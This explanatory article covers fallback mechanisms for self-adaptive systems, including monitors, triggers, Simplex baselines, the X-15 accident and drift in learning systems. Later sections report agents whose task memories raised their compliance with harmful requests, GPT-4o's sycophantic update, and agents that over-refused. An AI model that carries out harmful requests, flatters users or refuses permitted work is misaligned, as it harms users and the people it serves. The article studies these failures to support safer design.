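# Fallback mechanisms for self-adaptive systems: detecting harmful adaptation and returning to proven behaviour

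## What is a self-adaptive system, and what is its fallback for?

A self-adaptive system is a machine or program that changes its own configuration, parameters or learned behaviour during use, with little or no human action. For example, a web application may switch off its search function when too many visitors arrive. A newer example is a software agent that keeps notes on finished tasks and consults them on the next. Developers build such systems because they cannot foresee every condition of use, and for the same reason they cannot be sure that a change will help. Metzger, Quinton and colleagues (2019) point out in *Feature-Model-Guided Online Learning for Self-Adaptive Systems* that an adaptation may have no effect, only part of the intended effect, or a negative effect. A fallback is for the negative case. It includes everything needed to detect harmful adaptation, take control away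 from the changed behaviour and return the system to earlier behaviour backed by evidence of its safety.

### Two principles and a loop

The term "self-adaptive system" has no agreed definition. The computer scientist Danny Weyns works with two complementary principles. Under the external principle, as stated in *An Introduction to Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, 2020), an observer sees the system cope with change and uncertainty in its environment, in itself and in its goals, with little or no human help. Under the internal principle, the engineer builds the system in two distinct parts. The managed system does the work that users want done. The managing system monitors the managed system and its surroundings through a feedback loop and adjusts the managed system when necessary. Weyns's *Software Engineering of Self-Adaptive Systems* gives the example of a robot whose managed system navigates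 and carries loads, while its managing system changes the navigation strategy so that enough jobs get done in time.

Under these principles, a machine can be autonomous without being self-adaptive. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) does not count a parcel robot as self-adaptive if it has a single configuration and no means of adjusting it, however well it navigates on its own. An adaptive thermostat qualifies, although it is far less autonomous.

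The managing system works towards adaptation goals, which concern qualities such as speed, cost or failure rate. Diemert and Weber use a hypothetical water heater as their main example. Its controller sets the heating power from three quantities: the current temperature error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. It multiplies each by a number called a gain. The managing system can change the gains, and its goal is for the outflowing water to reach a newly raised target temperature in less than 60 seconds.

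The feedback loop usually follows a design from *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) called MAPE-K, which has four steps (monitor, analyse, plan, execute) around a shared store of knowledge. Monitoring records observations of the system and its environment. Analysis compares them with the adaptation goals and, if the system is missing a goal, generates candidate configurations. Planning picks the best candidate and works out how to move to it, and execution applies the change. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) gives the example of a drone in which monitoring observes the battery, analysis finds that energy is low, planning produces a route that abandons the mission for a safe landing, and execution lands the drone. The loop can act reactively, once the system has missed a goal, or proactively, when a miss is likely.

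This loop evaluates each change against the adaptation goals, which may not include safety. If the heater's only goal is to warm water quickly, new gains that do so but overshoot to a scalding temperature count as a success. A fallback therefore needs its own monitor and its own standard of acceptable behaviour, even if that monitor reads the same sensors as the loop.

### Four forms of adaptation

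The mildest form of self-adaptation is choosing among stored settings. In Metzger and colleagues' web application, a developer writes a rule that turns off the search feature above 1,000 simultaneous users, to try to keep response times under 500 milliseconds. Ten features that the system can switch on and off freely give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, but all of them exist before the system goes into service, so a developer with enough time could test each one. Control engineers have long used a version of this called gain scheduling, in which a controller looks up its gains according to the operating conditions. *Adaptive Control* (Landau, Lozano and colleagues, 2011) classes it as open-loop adaptation because nothing measures the effect of the new gains and feeds it back, so a wrong entry in the schedule stays wrong until somebody outside the scheme finds it.

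Tuning goes further, because the system computes new parameter values during operation from measurements of the process it controls. This is what Landau and colleagues mean by adaptive control proper. The system can arrive at values that no engineer has tried, but these may still be provably safe. Diemert and Weber note that designers can show in advance that a whole continuous range of gains is safe.

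Retraining changes the weights of a neural network, which makes proof in advance mostly impractical. Diemert and Weber replace their heater's conventional controller with a network and let the managing system alter its weights and even its number of layers. There are far too many possible networks to examine beforehand, so the managing system tests each candidate in a set of simulated scenarios before installing it. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, already does something similar in a commercial product, retraining its coding model Composer on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the cycle (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward). The company puts a version into service, turns billions of tokens of user interaction into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, tests the result and releases it. One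 round takes about five hours.

The last form leaves the weights alone and adds to a memory or a stock of skills. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, count this as full adaptation. For them a self-evolving agent is one that modifies its parameters, its context (which includes memory), its tools or its architecture on the basis of its own experience, with the aim of doing better later, and the change has to persist beyond the task that caused it. They write one step as

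Π′ = f(Π, τ, r)

where Π is the present agent, τ the record of what it did on a task, r the feedback it received, and Π′ the agent that results. The strategy f is good if it makes the total utility over a sequence of tasks as large as possible. A total can grow while single steps go backwards, so nothing in this objective requires that Π′ be at least as good as Π, or as safe. A language model that runs a communications network offers still more places for such changes: *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (2026) lists prompts, retrieval sources, workflow definitions and approval rules alongside learned models and controller parameters.

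### Learning before release and learning in use

A system can get all its behaviour from machine learning without being self-adaptive. Most language models learn before release, and then the developer freezes their weights. Gao and colleagues call such models static because they cannot change their parameters when they encounter something new. A heater that switches among ten hand-made settings, by contrast, is self-adaptive even though it learns nothing.

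Test results for a frozen system describe the same system that goes into service, so they stay informative as long as the conditions of use resemble the test conditions. If the system keeps learning, the results describe an earlier version. How well they still apply depends on how much the system has changed since testing, which its developer may not know.

A system with frozen weights can still change its behaviour if it has a growing memory. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports tests on agents that stored experience from harmless tasks only. The attack success rate, roughly the share of harmful instructions that the agents carried out, rose sharply in the first rounds and did not come down again. The line between a system that changes itself and one that people change is also blurred. Metzger and colleagues reserve the word "evolution" for modification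 by humans. Composer sits somewhere between the two, because engineers built and operate the pipeline but nobody writes or reads the change in behaviour that each round produces. The distinction matters little for a fallback, since an update can be harmful whoever started it.

### Baseline, monitor, switch and safe state

A fallback has a baseline, a monitor and a switch. The baseline is earlier behaviour backed by evidence that it is safe. The monitor checks whether the system's current behaviour has become worse than the baseline or come close to a safety limit. If it has, the switch returns control to the baseline. Kephart and Chess sketched all three parts in 2003 for an accounting system that upgrades itself. The system installs five new software modules, and within minutes its regression testers, programs that check whether existing functions still work, find faulty output in three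 of them. The system immediately returns to the old version, and then starts looking for the module at fault.

Returning to the baseline keeps the system working, but sometimes it is better to stop. To do that, a system needs a safe state, which is a condition it can hold for a long time without causing harm. Diemert and Weber describe a safety monitor for their heater that is independent of the controller. If the outflowing water exceeds 90 °C, the monitor closes a valve and cuts the power within two seconds, leaving the heater unable to heat water but harmless. The drone's safe state is on the ground. Getting there takes time and energy, so its monitor has to act while the drone still has enough of both.

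Weyns allows for a fallback within the managing system, which can switch to a degraded mode or hand the decision to a person if it cannot find a configuration that meets the goals in the time available. Control engineers more often keep the trusted part separate. In the Simplex architecture, for example, a simple, proven controller takes over from a more capable but unproven one when safety is at risk. *Assured autonomy* (2025) proposes a graded response in which a breach of a hard threshold narrows the range of permitted actions, persistent breaches bring back a conservative policy, and a lasting state of high risk requires human authorisation before the system commits to anything.

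### Two triggers

A monitor can have two quite different reasons for calling on the switch. The relative trigger fires when adapted behaviour is worse than the baseline. Let *a* be the rate of failures under adapted behaviour, *b* the rate under the baseline in comparable conditions, and *d* the smallest difference worth acting on. The condition is then

*a* > *b* + *d*.

The absolute trigger fires when a safety limit is near. With *s* for the distance between the present state and the limit, and *m* for the margin that the designers want to keep, the condition is

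*s* < *m*.

The two conditions have no term in common, and neither implies the other.

Composer's release test is an example of the relative kind. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that an updated version may be worse than the previous one in unexpected ways, so they run it against a set of evaluations and release it only if there is no significant regression, without reference to a safety limit. Diemert and Weber's heater with the neural network has a trigger of the absolute kind. The managing system tracks how long the outflowing water has been within 5% of the 90 °C limit (above 85.5 °C). If that time passes a set threshold, say 60 seconds in the last hour, the managing system takes a fail-safe action and resets the controller's configuration. This rule would fire even if the heater had behaved that way since it was installed.

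*The Story of Resilience, Part 3*, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, describes resilience as "optimizing utility whilst preserving safety in uncertain contexts", which helps to show why a system needs both the absolute and the relative trigger. Optimizing utility is more or less the idea of self-adaptation. The absolute trigger is for preserving safety. The relative trigger is for protecting utility, but it also helps preserve safety if the failures it counts include unsafe events.

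### A delivery robot

A hypothetical robot that carries parcels along city pavements illustrates the difference. Its maker trained a driving policy, here a neural network that turns camera images into steering and speed, then froze it and ran it long enough to establish that the robot gets stuck or lost on 2% of trips and a person has to rescue it. Rescues cost money, so the maker now lets the robot retrain the policy on the records of its own trips.

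The frozen policy is the baseline, and the maker keeps a copy of it. The safe state is standing still on the side of the pavement away from the road, where people can walk past. The monitor counts rescues and measures the distance to the kerb. Its relative trigger fires when the rescue rate is clearly above 2%, and its absolute trigger fires when a wheel comes within 20 centimetres of a busy road's kerb.

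Suppose the robot learns from a few bad trips to stop whenever it cannot detect the edge of the pavement. It now needs rescue on 5% of trips, but it never goes near the traffic. Only the relative trigger fires, and returning to the frozen policy fixes the problem.

Suppose instead that the robot stops waiting for somebody to clear café tables and parked bicycles out of its way, and learns to pass them on the road side. Rescues fall to 1%, so a monitor that counted only rescues would record the robot's best month so far. But the robot is repeatedly passing within a hand's breadth of moving cars, and only the absolute trigger fires in response.

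The absolute trigger can also fire when adaptation has done no harm. If scaffolding narrows the pavement so much that the frozen policy would steer just as close to the kerb, going back to that policy gains nothing, and the robot has to stop.

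## How can adaptation make behaviour worse than it was?

Adaptation can do harm even when every component works as designed. An adaptation rule changes the system in response to a signal, such as a tracking error, a prediction error or the number of times a delivery robot needs rescue. The rule can do harm if the signal is mostly noise, comes from the system's own guesses, or leaves out something that matters. How likely a monitor is to detect the harm depends on how fast it builds up and whether the system measures anything that changes with it.

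### Parameter drift

A simplified aircraft is enough to show how noise can ruin an adaptive controller. The aircraft has a damper, which resists pitching (rotation of the nose up or down). Let *x* be the pitch rate in degrees per second and *r* the pilot's command. Ten times a second a gyroscope gives a reading *y* = *x* + *n*, where *n* is random noise, and the damper pushes back in proportion to that reading. The next pitch rate is

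*x*′ = *x* − *ky* + *r*

where the gain *k* is the strength of the push. The designers want the aircraft to respond like an ideal one with *k* = 0.5 and no noise, so the controller also calculates *m*, the pitch rate that this ideal aircraft would have under the same commands. After each reading it adjusts the gain:

*k*′ = *k* + *g*(*y* − *m*)*y*

Here *g* is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The rule works well while the pilot manoeuvres. If *k* is too high, the aircraft responds too weakly, so (*y* − *m*) and *y* have opposite signs and the rule lowers *k*. If *k* is too low, the rule raises it.

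In straight flight the pilot commands nothing, so *m* is zero and the reading contains only noise and the aircraft's small reactions to it. The rule becomes *k*′ = *k* + *gy*². Since *y*² is never negative, the gain *k* can only rise. Without noise or commands, the pitch rate follows *x*′ = (1 − *k*)*x*. Once *k* exceeds 2, each correction overshoots by more than the deviation it should remove, and the aircraft oscillates with growing amplitude.

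If the noise has a standard deviation *σ*, the average of *y*² is 2*σ*²/(2 − *k*), which grows as the gain approaches the limit. With *σ* = 0.1 degrees per second and *g* = 0.001, the gain takes about 94 minutes of straight flight to climb from 0.5 to 2. The climb from 0.5 to 1 takes 52 minutes, and the climb from 1.5 to 2 takes only 10. A little manoeuvring would prevent this climb. At *k* = 1, a command that would make the ideal aircraft pitch at 1 degree per second lowers the gain about twelve times as fast as the noise raises it. Control engineers call input "persistently exciting" if it varies enough to hold the parameters in place.

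The gain *k* therefore drifts gradually until instability suddenly sets in. The tracking error gives little warning, since the typical reading grows only from 0.12 to 0.2 degrees per second while *k* triples from 0.5 to 1.5. It is better to monitor the gain itself, which is stored in the controller's memory. If the designers know the limit, a monitor could compare the gain with it long before the aircraft shakes.

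### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from 1959 to 1968, sometimes to the edge of space. The third aircraft carried an adaptive controller, the MH-96, whose gains had to suit both dense air and almost none. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the controller raised each gain until the system began to oscillate slightly, then tried to hold it near that critical value. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reconstruct the rule from published descriptions in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. The controller filtered its own output to isolate the frequencies at which instability would appear, then compared the magnitude of the filtered signal with a threshold. It lowered the gain if the magnitude was above the threshold and raised it if the magnitude was below.

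Under this rule, the controller raises the gain whenever it detects no oscillation. This was a mistake in quiet flight, much as it was in the simplified aircraft. The X-15's control linkages had some play, so small movements produced no response and no oscillation. NASA found during development that the gains then drifted above the critical value, and the controls shook when a larger movement took up the play. Engineers largely cured the shaking by slowing the servos and making the gain fall faster.

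Large commands caused a more dangerous problem. They could saturate the electronics, flattening the signal at its maximum. This hid the oscillation that the filter was meant to detect, so the controller raised the gain past the critical value. The servo loop became unstable, and the oscillation grew until the actuators were moving at full speed. Because the same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, saturation in one could take away control of the other. NASA describes two flights on which the pilot briefly had no roll control for this reason.

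The accident happened on 15 November 1967, on Flight 3-65-97, and killed the pilot, Major Michael Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the first and only accident to kill crew on an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, trace it to a motor in a wingtip experiment, which managers had not required anyone to test under flight conditions. A minute after launch the motor began to arc, disturbing the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Warning lights came on, control became unreliable, and the nose drifted slowly to the right. Adams was using his main attitude indicator in a mode that pilots rarely needed, and the evidence suggests that he responded to it as if it were in its normal mode. Ground controllers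 had seen erratic data but kept telling him that he looked good, and the aircraft then entered a spin.

Adams came out of the spin after three turns, in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into an oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

The electrical fault, the misread instrument and the false reassurance from the ground probably contributed most to the spin. Barshi and colleagues also partly blame the MH-96 for the spin, because its design allowed an internal failure to interfere with the pilot's control. They attribute the break-up to the loads from the controller's oscillation. They think Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation if he had switched the MH-96 off when he took manual control of the thrusters, as he was supposed to. He apparently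 forgot, under an extremely high workload. Treating his decisions as a separate cause would be unfair, because Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) argue in *The X-15 3-65 Accident* that the failures of power, control and instruments substantially affected them.

Dydek and colleagues analysed the flight as a control problem. They had no flight recordings, so they took the order of events from the radio transcript and simulated the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. The simulated X-15 drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the peak and went into a rolling dive with its gains oscillating. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking that preceded the real drift, or the recovery from the spin. With a modern adaptive controller in place of the MH-96, the simulated aircraft recovered and completed its manoeuvre.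 The new controller calculates how much of the tracking error comes from actuators reaching their limits (saturation) and adapts only to the rest, so saturation does not corrupt the adaptation as it did in the MH-96.

The paper's conclusion that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with today's methods is stronger than this kind of simulation can support. The 80% loss is a guess at what the arcing did. A simple automatic loop also replaced the pilot, so the simulation left out the possibility of a pilot misreading an instrument.

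The final oscillation destroyed the aircraft in seconds, and saturation could hide the signal that the controller relied on to prevent it. Slower problems were also hard to notice. NASA reports that pilots usually could not feel when the gains were far from their critical values, and that they generally did not notice electronic failures either, partly because the adaptive gain compensated. This was convenient on most of the 65 flights, and NASA judged the aircraft with the MH-96 superior to the other two for flights outside the atmosphere. But when adaptation compensates for a fault, it also removes symptoms that might have alerted a pilot or a monitor.

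### Learning from one's own outputs

The MH-96 responded to measurements of a physical system, but some machine-learning systems adapt to their own unverified predictions. Test-time adaptation updates a model during use on inputs that nobody has labelled with the right answers, for instance when a vision model trained on daylight images has to work at dusk. A common method adjusts the weights to make the model's predictions more confident.

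Suppose the delivery robot's network gives the probability *p* that the path ahead is blocked. Let *z* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is positive if the network leans towards "blocked" and negative if it leans towards "clear". The usual measure of uncertainty is the entropy, −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*). A small step that reduces it changes *z* in proportion to

*z* · *p*(1 − *p*)

This has the same sign as *z*, so the step increases the confidence of the network's current prediction, whether it is right or wrong.

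The harm spreads because different images share the same weights. In the simplest case, the network adds a single number *b* to *z* for every image. If the images that lean towards "clear" have the greater total pull at dusk, *b* moves in that direction, and some images that leaned slightly towards "blocked" now lean towards "clear". These add to the pull in the next round. Images classified as "blocked" with high confidence resist the shift, but there may be very few of them at dusk. The network can end up classifying every image as "clear", which researchers call collapse.

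The method often improves accuracy over a short run, because most of the guesses it reinforces are right. But errors can accumulate over a long run, so some designs restore the original weights at intervals. Collapse usually starts gradually and then speeds up. The system's own uncertainty measure does not help detect it, because that measure approaches its best possible value when the network gives the same confident answer to every image. A count of how often the robot reports a blocked path would be a better indicator.

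A system can also learn from its own outputs indirectly, by changing the world it then measures. *Online ML Self-adaptation in Face of Traps* (Töpfer, Plášil and colleagues, 2023) reports such a case from a simulation in which drones protect a field from birds and compete for a few charging places. A neural network predicts how long each drone will wait to charge. The researchers repeatedly ran the simulation and trained the network on the recorded waits, using the new predictions in the next run.

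When the network predicted short waits, the drones stayed over the field longer and reached the charger with emptier batteries. They then took longer to charge, and the waits grew. The network learned from these long waits and predicted more of them, so the drones came to charge much earlier and needed less time there, which made the waits short again. Each version of the network learned from waiting times that its own predictions then changed. As a result, the system alternated between charging the drones too little and protecting the crops too little.

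Drone losses and crop damage would reveal this oscillation within a few rounds, but the network's test score might not. The researchers split the recorded data at random into training and test sets, so both sets contained waits under the previous predictions. A network could score well on the test and still be wrong as soon as the drones acted on its new predictions. In their experience, training on several past rounds together prevented the oscillation. They suspect the network had been forgetting the earlier rounds.

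### Forgetting rare situations

A neural network stores different learned behaviours in the same weights. Training on new data changes those weights to reduce errors on that data, and ordinarily nothing protects behaviour that the new data do not exercise. The resulting loss of older abilities is called catastrophic forgetting. It is most dangerous when it affects behaviour needed in rare, serious situations, because the system may go through many rounds of training without encountering one.

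If the delivery robot crosses a tram line on one trip in 10,000 and retrains each week on its latest 500 trips, the chance that a week's data contain no tram line is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 95%. The chance of going 20 weeks without one is about 37%. The original frozen policy may have handled tram lines well because its maker deliberately put hundreds of examples into the training set. By the time the robot reaches a tram line again, many updates may have altered the weights that made it stop and look.

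The forgetting is gradual, but the first sign can be an accident. Even if the robot failed at every tram line, its overall failure rate would rise by only 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice against a normal rescue rate of 2%. Keeping data from the last few rounds, which worked for Töpfer's drones, helps only with situations that recur every few rounds. For rarer situations, the maker has to keep old examples in the training data permanently or test each new version on stored examples.

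### Improving the wrong measure

Adaptation can also do harm while improving the number it is meant to improve, because that number is not what its designers care about. One example is the robot that learned to pass café tables on the road side. Cutting its rescues from 2% to 1% of trips avoids 1,000 rescues in 100,000 trips. If the new habit also causes one collision with a car in those 100,000 trips, and a collision is as bad as 10,000 rescues, the change does ten times as much harm as good. More learning makes the problem worse, because every trip that goes well reinforces the habit.

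The gap between measure and goal is often less dramatic. Töpfer and colleagues judged their networks by prediction error, but they wanted undamaged crops and drones that did not run out of battery. Their waiting-time network seemed useful when they compared it with fixed guesses of 0 and 100 time steps. When they tried a range of fixed guesses, always predicting about 35 steps worked about as well as the network. Many other things affected crops and batteries, so better predictions of the wait did not necessarily improve either. In one case, a change to the network improved overall results without necessarily reducing its prediction error.

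Another of their networks was supposed to predict how much charge a drone would have left when it reached the charger. The training data included drones that had recharged in the meantime, so the network instead learned to predict the battery level with or without charging. The researchers found the mistake by plotting predictions against true values, and the network did much better once they removed the irrelevant records.

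Online learning did help in a second task, where a model predicted how many birds would attack later in the day. Crop damage was 25.6% with the predictions and 34.7% under the best rule without them. The simulated birds followed a fixed daily pattern that the drones' decisions could not change, and the drones could use that pattern to choose when to charge.

Depending on the change, harm from a wrong measure can be complete after one update or grow as the system finds better ways to raise its score. Either way, only a separate measurement, such as the robot's distance from the kerb, will reveal the harm.

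### Memory from harmless tasks

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* found that memories of harmless tasks alone made its agents less safe. The agents were built on seven language models, all released in 2025 or earlier, and took notes while they worked on websites or in a simulated household. Before each new task, the agent retrieved the three most relevant notes and added them to its instructions.

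In the offline version of the experiment, the researchers built the memory in advance and froze it. They measured safety on three sets of harmful requests that were separate from the tasks in the memory: the 100 harmful browser tasks in BrowserART, 657 web cases from Agent-SafetyBench, and 269 hazardous household instructions from SafeAgentBench. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged the results. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, before and after the agents received their memory.

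| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
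| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

Some of these differences are small. Claude's rise on BrowserART is six requests out of 100, which might be chance on its own. But the rate rose in all 21 comparisons, which is hard to explain by chance.

In the online version, the agents kept adding notes as they worked, and the researchers repeated the safety tests after every 10 web tasks or 20 household tasks. After the early rise, none of the seven models returned to its starting level. In the longest run, of more than 800 steps, Qwen3-32B's rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to over 55%. That is only about 20 more of the 657 cases, from one model, so it is weak evidence that safety keeps declining indefinitely, but it counts against the idea that more harmless experience would eventually repair the damage.

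Longer instructions can make language models perform worse, regardless of content. To rule out length as the cause, the researchers removed the notes and padded the system instructions to the same length. GPT-4o's rate on BrowserART was 37% with neither notes nor padding, 51% with the notes and 38% with the padding, so the content of the notes mattered. The notes recorded how to complete tasks but included little about when to refuse. Retrieving more notes at once made the agents even less safe.

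Human annotators examined the cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. They attributed most of these cases to notes about how to carry out actions, either general routines or steps that are harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting a flame. In other cases, which made up 39% of Claude's household cases, the notes had corrected the format of the agent's output, so that it could complete a task it had previously failed. Part of the rise in attack success therefore comes from the agent becoming more competent, which is still harmful but calls for a different remedy.

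The researchers also tested a more realistic mixture of harmless and harmful tasks, in which memories of completed harmful tasks made GPT-4o less safe. Memories of refusals largely prevented the rise in attack success, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too much. An agent's ordinary task records would show this as a falling success rate, but they would not show the loss of safety in an agent that had met only harmless requests, because those requests gave it no reason to refuse.

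## What behaviour should the system return to, and how is it restored?

When a monitor detects a harmful adaptation, something else has to take control. The delivery robot's maker kept a copy of the frozen policy for this purpose. The robot could also hand control to a much simpler controller, follow fixed rules, stop, or call a person. The choice depends on how each option can fail, how much performance would be lost with it, and how good the evidence for it is.

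### The last known good version

The obvious baseline is the last version of the system that worked acceptably. Test results and a record in service provide evidence of how it behaves, and returning to it discards only what the system has learned since. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began withdrawing the update three days later and gave users an earlier version. People decided when to withdraw the update and what to replace it with, but a self-adaptive system can use the same kind of baseline.

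A record in service is weak evidence about rare events. If the robot's frozen policy has completed 30,000 trips without a collision, its true collision rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000. (The upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of trips.)

It can also be hard to tell which version was the last good one if harm builds up slowly. In the aircraft example, a copy saved ten minutes before the gain reached its limit of 2 would have a gain of about 1.5, three times the intended value, even though the aircraft was still flying normally. An older version that passed a full set of tests is usually a better choice than the newest one that raised no alarm.

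### A simple verified controller

In the Simplex architecture, the baseline is a separate controller that does not adapt. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed the design as a way to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. The baseline controller only has to keep the system safe, so it can be simple enough for engineers to prove properties of it.

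What they prove concerns a set of states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all safety constraints and operational limits. The recoverable states are a subset of these. If the baseline takes over in a recoverable state, all future states are recoverable too. In one common method, which *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes, the recoverable region is an ellipsoid containing every state *x* with

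*x*ᵀ*Px* < 1

where *x* lists the system's deviations from its target (in position and speed, for example) and *P* is a matrix that belongs to the chosen controller gains.

The delivery robot allows a simpler calculation. Suppose its baseline controller does nothing but brake. At speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and deceleration *a*, the robot needs a distance of

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

to stop. At 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, that is 1.05 metres. A robot that is heading straight for the kerb from 0.8 metres away is in an admissible state, because it is still on the pavement, but it is not in a recoverable one. The baseline has to take over earlier.

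Falling back to a verified controller reduces performance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, which keeps military aircraft from flying into the ground. Its baseline is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. This saves the aircraft but does nothing for the pilot's mission. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2022), from the Safety Critical Systems Club, a professional network for safety engineers, describes a similar arrangement for machine learning. A channel of traditional software is always safe but may perform very poorly, and a switch selects whether its output or the learned model's output reaches the rest of the system. Much of the safety evidence is then needed for the traditional software and the switch, and less is needed for the learned model.

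*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the proof holds only if the system starts in a recoverable state and both the safe controller and the switching module run correctly in every control cycle. The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If both controllers share a computer and it crashes, neither can act.

### Fixed rules

A third option is a set of hand-written rules, which an engineer can read and which have usually run the same kind of equipment for years. An AI system that controls cooling in Google's data centres has such rules as its backup (DeepMind, 2018). If the AI violates a safety constraint, control moves automatically to a neutral state, and the site's ordinary rules take over if the plant has to leave AI control.

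These rules probably waste energy. DataCentreNews UK reports average energy savings of around 30% in the first months of AI control. If that saving is relative to the rules, returning to the rules raises energy use by about 43% (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43). The rules are also incomplete. DeepMind (2016) said it used machine learning partly because nobody can write rules for every operating scenario, such as every change in the weather. A gap in the rules may only waste electricity in a data centre, but it could cause an accident in a vehicle.

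### A safe state or a human operator

Stopping is the simplest fallback to justify, because engineers can often establish by inspection that a stationary robot or an unpowered heater is harmless. However, a stopped system does none of its work. Stopping also fails as a fallback if it is itself dangerous, as it would be for a robot in the middle of a tram crossing, or if the system cannot reach the safe state in time.

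A person can deal with situations that no designer foresaw. At DeepMind's data centres, human operators can always override the AI system. But an override is useful only if somebody notices the problem, knows what to do and has time to do it. The X-15's pilot, under an extreme workload, apparently forgot to switch off his adaptive controller. In 2012, a system at the trading firm Knight Capital sent staff 97 emails referring to an error before the market opened. The SEC, the American securities regulator, found that nobody acted on them. Nobody had designed the emails as alerts, so the fault lay more with the alarm than with the staff. If the fallback is a person, the evidence for it has to include trials in which real operators take over from the adapted system at awkward moments.

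### Proven for which conditions?

All of this evidence comes from particular conditions. In the braking example, the proof assumes dry pavement, where the robot needs 1.05 metres to stop. It does not apply if ice reduces the deceleration to 0.5 metres per second squared, because the robot then needs 2.55 metres and can no longer recover from many states that were recoverable on dry pavement.

A baseline's failure rate depends on conditions in the same way. Suppose the frozen policy needs rescue on 1% of dry trips and 11% of icy trips. If 10% of the test trips were icy, its overall test rate is 2%. In a winter month with 60% icy trips, its rate would be 7%. An adapted policy with a rate of 5% that month would look worse than the baseline's 2% test rate, but returning to the baseline would mean more rescues.

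*Dealing with Drift of Adaptation Spaces in Learning-based Self-Adaptive Systems* (Gheibi and Weyns, 2024) studied a case in which changed conditions made a whole set of options worse. The adaptation space is the set of configurations a system can choose from, together with their expected quality. The test case was DeltaIoT, which is based on 16 battery-powered sensors at the Belgian university KU Leuven that pass messages to a central gateway. Four of the sensors can each divide their messages between two routes in six ways, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 configurations. More transmission power reduces packet loss, the share of messages that are lost, but drains the batteries faster.

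Before the network went into service, its stakeholders marked and ranked three classes of results. In each cycle, the managing system estimated the packet loss and energy use of candidate configurations, and a classifier assigned each candidate to a class. The system then chose a configuration from the best class it found. After cycle 250, network conditions changed, as they might if building work caused interference, and most configurations no longer fitted any class. At first the system set poorly fitting candidates aside as outliers, but after more than ten of them, it accepted the classifier's best guess.

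The researchers compared this classifier with an ideal one, which they built afterwards from the results of every configuration in every cycle. The table gives the averages, with energy in millicoulombs.

| Measure | Classifier | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packet loss | original | 9.91% | 38.03% |
| Packet loss | ideal | 10.66% | 17.65% |
| Energy | original | 14.64 | 14.83 |
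| Energy | ideal | 14.66 | 14.53 |
| Utility (0 to 1) | original | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Utility (0 to 1) | ideal | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The original classifier performed as well as the ideal one before the change, which is as much evidence as one could ask of a baseline, yet it caused most of the problems afterwards. Even with the ideal classifier, packet loss rose by 7 percentage points, so a better choice among known classes would not have restored the old performance. The ideal classifier serves only as a benchmark, because the network could not have used a classifier that took three days to compute and relied on data from later cycles.

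If drift goes far enough, no configuration meets the goals. Gheibi and Weyns note that the system may have to switch to a fail-safe strategy, even if that strategy is not the best available. For a sensor network, this could mean transmitting at full power until somebody revises the goals. They propose another layer of learning that detects new classes of results and shows them to an operator, who ranks them before the system updates its classifier. This is a better use of a person than an emergency takeover, because the operator has time to think and people should decide whether to accept more lost messages or more battery drain.

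### Objective ARC3-2

Objective ARC3-2 in the Safety Critical Systems Club's guidance requires that "computation behaviour is appropriate before, during and after an adaptation". It rests on four observations: adaptations should start from a known baseline, the system may be in use when a request to adapt arrives, no adaptation is instantaneous, and the process can fail. According to the guidance, the best response to a failed adaptation is often to return to the "last known good" configuration, which the system must have stored beforehand.

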